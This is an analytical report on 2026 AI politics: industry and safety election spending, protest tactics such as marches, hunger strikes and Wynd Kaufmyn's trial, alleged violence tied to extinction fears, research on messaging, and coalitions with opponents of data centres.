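On most of these counts, the side that wanted stricter rules spent as much as its opponents or more, but it did not necessarily have more money behind it. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Meta had set aside another $65 million for state candidates and that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. All of these sums were small compared with Elon Musk's total of more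 than $445 million.

Both main networks largely withdrew after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He attributes the withdrawal to public anger about data centres and jobs. In exit polls, a majority of voters said AI and data centres mattered to their choice. Primaries are also cheaper to influence, because few people vote in them and many candidates are unknown.

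### What the winners owe

Public First helped elect Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote one of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Electing members like these may matter more than winning many seats, since other legislators often rely on colleagues who know a technical subject.

Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed do not share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and has said AI could "destroy our kids". Others are closer to its views, including Jimmy Panetta of California, who stressed American competitiveness.

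The network may not need many loyal members of Congress, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop a bill. Leading the Future intends to spend again in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates the industry supports.

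## Which tactics work: marches, blockades, hunger strikes and messages

Most groups that want to stop AI don't have millions to spend on elections. They march, hand out leaflets, block office doors and visit legislators, and they disagree about whether breaking the law helps their cause.

### Lawful pressure or civil disobedience

In 2024 Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, both active in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, threw them out, as Goldman reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). They then founded Stop AI.

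PauseAI's leaders believe that politicians will act when enough ordinary people ask them to in ways that are hard to dismiss. The group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that expert concern and polls showing public concern do not produce laws by themselves, so people have to organise, as they did over nuclear weapons and climate change. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to trespass or block entrances, and it counts property damage as violence. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the *Guardian*, in an article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, that direct action is "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke "an immune response" from society and to let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

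Stop AI's organisers say that nonviolent movements can win quickly once enough people cooperate. They drew on Gene Sharp, an American political scientist whose 1973 catalogue of nonviolent methods includes sit-ins, obstruction and seeking imprisonment. An arrest attracts reporters, and a trial makes a jury hear evidence about extinction. Reichstadter, who has since left the group, told Morgan (2026) that he wanted "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back" and was not necessarily trying to reach everybody.

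Pull the Plug, a newer British group, also favours disruption. In autumn 2026 a few of its members interrupted a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything similar, wanted to show other frightened people that they were not powerless. A month earlier another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave an angry speech, and the video got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Disruption can bring a small group a large audience, but the two sides disagree about what that audience concludes.

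### Marches and volunteers

Protests against advanced AI started very small and have grown. PauseAI drew about 20 people in London in May 2024. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives the later London figures up to February 2026, except the November figure, which is from the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The San Francisco estimate is from Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

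| Date | City | Organisers | Estimated attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | PauseAI | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak; 500 over the whole day, according to Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds |

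Some of the growth in February came from working with a second group, whose supporters had many other complaints about AI. PauseAI UK organised the November march, so it can now attract hundreds under its own name. But that march came two months after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when far more people were worried, and the attendance estimate is too vague to show that it was bigger than February's. Even 500 marchers would be only about one in 18,000 Londoners.

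Volunteer sign-ups rose much more sharply. PauseAI had roughly 50 a week before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, about 100 a week after it, and 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which makes it harder to separate their effect from that of the news. The news is the more likely cause of most of the increase, since sign-ups were still only about 50 a week by early summer, even after February's march, the largest AI protest Britain had seen.

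Signing up takes little effort, and nobody has published how many of the 681 are still active. But Fournes said many existing volunteers had begun to give the cause far more time. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, noticed the change while handing out leaflets in south London, where somebody stopped to talk every few minutes. Many wanted to discuss AI's effects on schools and office work, and young people more often brought up "killing everyone".

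The wording of a demand also affects who comes. The novelist Robin Sloan joined Stop the AI Race's San Francisco march on 11 July because he admired its single demand for a conditional pause. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march with the vaguer message that AI is bad. The organisers of the February march in London welcomed people with almost any objection to AI. Their crowd seems to have been bigger than San Francisco's in March, but a crowd with many complaints is harder for a company or a minister to satisfy.

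### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, calling on the company to stop its race to build general intelligence. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started his own outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. Reichstadter went 30 days without food. *Business Insider* and *The Verge* covered the protests, but neither company responded, according to Morgan.

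A hunger striker puts pressure on an opponent who fears public blame. Few people had heard of these two men, and there is no sign that Anthropic or Google lost customers or staff because of the strikes. The strikes got some press coverage for the demand for a halt, but they put the strikers' health at considerable risk.

Dario Amodei called for a slower pace a year later, but he attributed his change of mind to automated AI research and the Hugging Face break-in, neither of which resulted from a protest.

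### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI's most important legal test began on 22 February 2025, when members chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on a public pavement a few feet away, but they refused. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, was among them, and the district attorney charged her with four misdemeanours.

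The defendants wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness, so in November 2025 an investigator working for their defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served him with a subpoena. Members of the group say the court voided it after Kirchner, a co-defendant, missed a hearing (SFGATE, *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*).

Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. She relied on the necessity defence, in which a defendant argues that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. In California the defendant must show there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher, testified for her.

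The jury rejected the defence and convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*). The verdict does not show why. Jurors could have doubted that AI threatens human survival, or accepted the danger but thought that blocking one door would not reduce it. They might also have thought that she could have protested on the pavement instead.

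Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because, according to Kaufmyn's lawyer, it raised free speech problems. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, fined her, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off the fines with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer expected her to serve seven days, since each day in jail counts as two. She surrendered on 14 August 2026, aged 69, which would have put her release at about 21 August, though that date is unconfirmed.

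Kaufmyn's supporters called her the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal, said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV. The comparison overstates her impact so far. Parks's arrest in 1955 set off a bus boycott that tens of thousands of people kept up for more than a year, whereas about 20 people attended the press conference on Kaufmyn's sentence.

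The case gave an eminent researcher the chance to explain the danger to a jury and put Kaufmyn's views in newspapers abroad, but it won no concession from OpenAI. Stop AI has since begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, legislators are the people who need to stop the companies, a view PauseAI's leaders would share.

### Threats and violence

Two episodes have linked fear of extinction to violence. Both rest largely on allegations that no court has decided.

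The first involves Kirchner, who had often spoken publicly in favour of nonviolence. In November 2025 he argued with other members of Stop AI over how to word a demonstration's message. Members say that he later hit the group's leader, Matthew Hall, who had denied him access to its money, and that he said he no longer believed in nonviolence. The group expelled him. When he disappeared, members warned the police and several AI companies that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November.

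Goldman reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to kill people at OpenAI. City Journal found it unclear whether he was the man in an emergency call about threats near one of the company's offices. No attack on the company followed. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

On 10 April 2026 a man attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary device. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors allege in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled to the city to kill Altman and was carrying a document that opposed AI and called for AI executives to be killed. He also faces state charges, including attempted murder.

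Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The defence has called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

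He had some contact with both protest groups. PauseAI says he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI says he joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after members told him it would.

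Both groups condemned the attack, and PauseAI banned him. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Fortune (2026). KRDO reported that OpenAI said robust debate is part of a healthy democracy but violence against anyone is not.

Critics said condemnation was not enough. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argued that young, anxious people can become radicalised when prominent figures keep telling them that extinction is near, even if nobody encourages violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar argument after Kirchner's disappearance.

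If the document is genuine, ideas about AI probably influenced the choice of target. It is much harder to tell whether those ideas caused the violence, because someone in a psychotic state may act on whatever frightens him most. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, and only these two cases link fear of extinction to alleged violence, so the warnings very rarely lead to an attack.

PauseAI replies that people who fear for their future will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements some would act alone with nobody to restrain them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, makes a similar argument about her group. The argument is plausible but almost impossible to test, since nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. If the allegations are true, the groups' rules kept violent talk off their forums but did not prevent the attack.

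Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy machines. He also expects more violence if governments ignore demands for a say over AI. The *Guardian* listed several other incidents from 2026, including shots fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres and broken windows at an AI institute in Montreal. As far as the reports show, these incidents concerned data centres rather than extinction.

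### Do radicals help moderates?

A movement's most extreme groups can make its moderates look reasonable or make the whole cause look dangerous. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. The best-known experiments on it concern movements that aren't about AI.

In 2022, the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme demands did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to increase support for PauseAI, but Stop AI's blockades might increase it.

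In six earlier experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that participants were less supportive of movements that blocked roads or vandalised property. In five of the six, participants also became less supportive of the cause itself. Fournes's fear of an "immune response" is therefore reasonable. The two sets of results are compatible, since a blockade could draw sympathisers to PauseAI while reducing the total number of people who want a pause.

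Outside the laboratory, researchers surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. This is a correlation, so something else might explain it.

The contrast works only if people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, but PauseAI and Stop AI are new and have similar names. After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". Anyone who confuses the two groups will blame PauseAI for Stop AI's blockades instead of finding it moderate by comparison. Elmore hopes this will change as the public learns more about AI.

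All these studies measured what people said about a movement. None measured whether legislators changed a law, and none weighed any gain in support against harm to victims or the consequences of arrests.

### Which warnings persuade people?

Stop AI used to chant "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". After Hall became its leader in October 2025, he wanted a more hopeful message because he thought very frightened people "just kind of shut down". This was one of the disagreements before Kirchner left.

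Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested Hall's intuition. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. In total, each message appeared about

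1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,540 times.

A simple way to score such a test is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

For example, if a message was shown 3,540 times, and 1,100 people chose it as the most compelling and 700 as the least, it would score about +0.11. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the separate ratings Hoes and Gilardi used.

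| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference between its three messages | Women, and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Mental health | Below zero, but about zero without one unpopular message | People aged 35 to 44 |
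| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly something can grow when it keeps doubling, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot than a machine takeover, which nobody has experienced.

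Every question in the test produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must average zero, and some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. The test therefore shows that warnings about jobs appeal to more Americans than warnings about extinction do, but not that warnings about extinction fail. Nobody in the study had to sign a petition or go to a meeting. In the researchers' own focus groups, people worried about their jobs often saw retraining as their personal responsibility and rarely thought of political action, so the most popular message might produce few activists.

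The events of 2026 also complicate the recommendation. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of prominent extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public. Ten months after they published this, Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, and PauseAI had its best week of recruitment on record. Its 681 sign-ups amount to about seven for every million people his posts reached. A message can leave most people unmoved and still bring a small organisation a record number of volunteers in a week. Coxon had just resigned from a leading AI company, which probably gave his warning an influence that an anonymous sentence in a survey cannot reproduce.

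A group trying to win over a majority of voters would do better to talk about jobs and children, but it can still recruit a few hundred people willing to volunteer in the evenings by talking about extinction.

### Lobbying, news and lasting change

ControlAI lobbies legislators directly rather than gathering crowds. By December 2025 it counted more than 100 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament, roughly one in 15, as supporters of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. This result is easier to connect to the tactic than the result of a march would be, because the group approaches legislators and asks them to sign a statement. But some may have agreed already, and signing doesn't commit them to vote for a particular bill. The statement also falls short of the worldwide ban that ControlAI wants. Transformer noted in early 2026 that Britain still lacked even basic AI regulation.

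The largest political changes of 2026 followed news rather than protest. Bernie Sanders's office cited that summer's security incidents in support of his bill to ban superintelligence. Public attention jumped in September after warnings from two insiders, Coxon and Amodei.

Campaigners may still have affected how people responded to the news. Sanders's bill resembles proposals that Stop AI and ControlAI had promoted for years, and PauseAI already had groups in 17 countries when worried people looked for one to join. The movement was able to hold protests in three capitals that week in September 2026 because it already existed. This kind of influence is hard to measure because it appears only when something else has alarmed the public.

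Protest has a clearer record against particular AI systems. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for a system. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their exam grades, and residents blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. Pi and colleagues chose cases for their variety, so the cases cannot show how often protest succeeds. They did find that it helps to have a visible harm with an identifiable cause, allies and publicity, a regulator with the power to act, and an opponent that would lose little by giving way.

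Campaigners against superintelligence have few of these advantages. Nobody has yet suffered the harm they fear, no regulator has clear power to prevent it, and the companies would lose their main business if they halted. People who oppose a data centre have a specific building to object to, a planning committee to persuade and a date for the vote. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, a rural charity's list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000.

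Pi and colleagues also found that victories were often partial or temporary. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. A company that agreed to pause under public pressure could also reverse its decision, which is one reason PauseAI and Stop AI want governments to make a halt compulsory.

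## Can the camps act together?

Many people who campaigned against AI in 2026 had little interest in the risk of human extinction. They objected to a data centre near their home, a chatbot that befriended their child, or software that copied their work. Campaigners against superintelligence want these people as allies because their own marches draw a few hundred people at most. That year the two groups marched together in London, endorsed the same declaration in the United States and shared a stage in Washington.

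### A joint march in London

Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. It campaigns mainly against harms from AI products already in use. The group says on its website that it objects to "a handful of AI billionaires" making everyone's decisions, not to AI itself. It also repeats experts' fears that AI could go rogue once essential infrastructure depends on it.

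The group's main demand is for the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In a citizens' assembly, a small number of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, hear from experts, discuss the evidence and recommend a policy. Climate campaigners have asked for assemblies too, but Transformer notes that such demands have rarely made much progress.

Pull the Plug and PauseAI organised the march of 28 February 2026 with several smaller groups. It went from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google DeepMind. In a statement summarised in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the organisers kept their demands separate, asking for both binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. These demands could conflict, because Pull the Plug wants a procedure for choosing an outcome,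 and an assembly might hear the evidence and decide against the pause that PauseAI wants.

The speeches were just as varied. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Afterwards, dozens of people gathered in a Bloomsbury church hall for a model assembly run by Assemble, which promotes such assemblies. They discussed their hopes and fears and, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, developed a strategy for building the movement.

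The organisers considered the march a great success. *One year of PauseAI UK* says it brought together "historically opposed" interests and that the two main groups turned out in equal numbers. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes a less happy marcher, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction. He thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and felt he was helping a general left-wing campaign against big technology companies.

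Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) gives his complaint some support. It describes the march's message as close to Extinction Rebellion's three demands, one of which is for citizens' assemblies. A supporter of that group could have joined the march without changing any view about superintelligence.

The two main groups also disagree about tactics. Some of Pull the Plug's activists came from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and they interrupt industry events such as the London dinner with the Nvidia executive. PauseAI forbids trespass, so it can join them in a lawful march but not in a campaign of disruption.

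### From New Orleans to Washington

The Future of Life Institute built a broader alliance in the United States. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a meeting in New Orleans, including trade unionists, church leaders, conservative academics and progressive organisers. They did not know who else was coming. The organisers deliberately left out industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

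*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, contains 33 principles. It would prohibit superintelligence on the same conditions as the institute's 2025 statement. It also calls for off-switches on powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, and tests of whether chatbots make users more suicidal. Under the declaration, executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

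The endorsers include PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Several organisations that work mainly on present harms also joined, including Public Citizen and Common Cause. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the Signal Foundation and co-founded the AI Now Institute, endorsed it personally.

Neither the AI Now Institute nor DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, is on the list of organisations, though that does not prove that either refused. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute had launched its own coalition of more than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and other groups, which supported a "People's AI Action Plan" in opposition to President Trump's AI plan.

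The declaration's wording suggests that gaining such broad support meant leaving some subjects out. It covers children, jobs, privacy and monopolies, but never mentions racial discrimination, data centres, electricity or water. Discrimination has been central to AI ethics since before ChatGPT, but Bannon and progressive groups would struggle to agree on it, which may be why it is missing.

On 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The speakers came for different reasons. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' federation, told Axios beforehand that politicians should treat safety as just as important as innovation. She pointed to an agreement in which Microsoft promised not to train AI on students'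 data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both AI and social media.

Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Both thought the heads of technology companies had too much power over AI, but they proposed conflicting remedies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers" and called for removing all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted to cut China off from American chips, and preferred executive action because Congress would take too long.

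A treaty needs China's cooperation, which Bannon's measures would make harder to get. News reports of the assembly mention no joint proposal and name no AI company head or member of Trump's administration among the speakers. The declaration from March therefore remains the alliance's only common programme. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, but nothing shows that it persuaded her.

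### Data centres and the November ballots

The most successful part of the backlash against AI, local opposition to data centres, developed separately. On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people opposed to a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta, came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than a hundred spoke, almost two-thirds of them mentioned water, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m. The township paused data centre development for six months, and the developer withdrew.

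Similar fears have drawn people into politics elsewhere. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes Bart and Amy Snyder, Indiana farmers who learned that a data centre would stand 300 yards from their home. They feared for the local groundwater and began campaigning to vote out three county officials who had backed the project. Other opponents complain about noise, higher electricity bills or the loss of a rural landscape.

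Understanding AI considers fears about data centres' water use exaggerated, because they use little compared with farms and factories. That is true nationally, though a large data centre could still strain a small local supply. The worry about bills is better founded, since utilities sometimes charge all customers for the new equipment that data centres need.

In November 2026, voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, while Giella reports in *Newsweek* that 46 of 47 passed. The totals differ, probably because the two outlets included different measures, but the industry won only once in each count.

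Little suggests that extinction risk played any part in these votes. The measures concerned land and buildings, and few opponents surveyed in August gave a general distrust of AI as their reason. Many opponents do not recognise themselves in the industry's description of them. Sandy Bahr, who directs a Sierra Club chapter in Arizona, told the Miami Herald that she had not been called a "doomer" before.

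Sanders has tried to join the two causes. In his Senate speech in December, he called the ballot results "an unmistakable message" to Congress, then warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The votes show that people will act against AI companies, but they aren't evidence of support for his ban on superintelligence, since a voter who wants lower electricity bills may be content if the data centre goes somewhere else.

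Developers often move a withdrawn project to another location. After one withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles away. The factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centres face almost no opposition. Local campaigns can delay the industry and raise its costs, but each protects only one place, and a company can train a dangerous model elsewhere.

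### Three demands compared

The table compares the usual view in each camp on three demands. Individuals often differ.

| Camp | Halt to training larger models | Data centre moratorium | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence | Some do, because it would slow the growth of computing power | Yes, though nobody could sue after extinction |
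| Slow down under rules | Only if a model fails its tests or crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards | Mostly no, because the companies in this camp need data centres | Yes; Amodei wants careless companies to stay liable even if they obey every federal rule |
| Build faster | No, because delay costs lives and helps China | No, for the same reasons | Mostly under existing law |
| Put present harms first | Divided; Torres supports a moratorium, but others think superintelligence is a fantasy | Often yes, because of pollution, energy use and corporate power | Yes; DAIR wants companies to answer for what their products produce |
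| Data centre opponents | Few raise it | Yes, at least near their homes | Few raise it |

Liability has the widest support. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, 72% believed AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But supporters of liability may want different laws. The declaration calls for prison for some executives, while many accelerationists think existing law is enough. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but said its liability provisions would need more work.

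A data centre moratorium could do more to hold an alliance together. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". Local opponents would get an immediate reprieve, and campaigners for workers, children and AI safety would gain leverage over the industry. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said the proposal reflected a "real concern". The alliance would still have to agree on what counted as comprehensive legislation. Meanwhile, companies could keep training models in their existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

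### What divides the allies

People who fear superintelligence think AI is becoming extremely powerful, but many of their potential allies think it is overhyped. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that many people in the labour movement see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance. He said Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

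Bender and Hanna (2026) rejected the alliance outright in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. They played clips from a panel Sanders hosted in April with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and responded to Tegmark's phrase "Bernie to Bannon coalition" with "endless screaming". Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned labour and data centres only in asides. Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that progressives were wrongly treating the enemy of their enemy as a friend.

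Maréchal also said that progressive non-profits advise her to work with people who fear extinction, because the same policies would reduce discrimination too. She replied that this is impossible because the risk is "made up". Her reply does not follow, because a rule requiring outside audits could catch biased software even if half its supporters wanted it to prevent a danger that never arrived.

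Hanna argues more persuasively that laws aimed at the wrong danger take up legislators' time. She said California's SB 1047 had prevented action on discrimination, labour and copyright. But the example is weak, because in the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed a law requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data.

The argument about hype has also changed since that episode. Hanna dismissed the claim that leading companies used AI to write almost all their code. By December 2026, AI was writing most of those companies' code. Unions worried about jobs have reason to take that capability seriously, whatever they think about extinction.

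Allies also disagree about whether they would welcome an AI that a regulator had licensed as safe. The declaration supports "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", and PauseAI lets its members use AI. At the London march, some people told Transformer that they thought most uses of AI were frivolous and doubted that the benefits would ever outweigh the downsides. A musician suggested licensing only legitimate uses. An illustrator carried a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". If researchers solved alignment, PauseAI would have much of what it wants, but the illustrator would still lose work to a machine trained on her pictures.

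Money causes further distrust. Maréchal (2026) objects in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* that effective altruists are flooding technology policy with money. She regards the safety movement and the accelerationists as rival branches of TESCREAL. The Future of Life Institute can outspend most of its partners. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states. Pull the Plug has a related problem. Its organisers say that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds it.

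The election networks have given the left a more specific grievance. In North Carolina, the safety-minded network Public First supported Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Sanders's supporters could reasonably object to joining a movement whose donors help defeat their candidates.

Maréchal's objections to Bannon are political as well as financial. She argues that technology policy is now part of a struggle between fascism and democracy, and that experts who keep working with both parties as usual are appeasing an authoritarian government. People who mainly fear for American democracy have a strong reason to refuse Bannon as an ally, while those who think everyone may die within a decade are likely to accept almost anyone.

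### A broad coalition or a clear message

The practical argument for an alliance is that the safety movement is small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the movement's donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions, yet the public still ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Transformer argues that hedged demands such as a conditional pause can rally only so many people, and that anger at unaccountable billionaires reaches many more. Lurken of Pull the Plug adds that a campaign can talk about both how AI affects people now and less likely but very serious dangers.

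Some people who fear extinction think acting together would blur their message. The researcher Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, expects a mass movement to fall for reductive slogans and "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals. Others worry that talk of chatbots and deepfakes leads audiences to imagine a slightly better chatbot when they hear the word "superintelligence". Voters who don't understand the danger might not accept demanding measures to prevent it, such as a treaty with China or strict limits on chips.

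Michaël Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race's San Francisco march in March 2026 on this principle. He told Understanding AI that he had chosen a demand that company leaders and employees might accept, rather than trying to hold the largest possible protest. During his hunger strike in 2025 he had asked Google DeepMind for a similar promise. Four months later a journalist at Davos asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and he answered "I think so". Trazzi credits the strike, though Hassabis may already have held that view. The specific question at least produced an answer that campaigners can quote to him, which a march with many demands is less likely to produce.

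The choice matters less when allies support the same bill for their own reasons. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 and won its members control over digital copies of themselves. In 2024 it endorsed SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that safety groups had promoted. Supporting the bill did not require the actors to give up their own fight over pay and digital copies, or the safety groups to join it.
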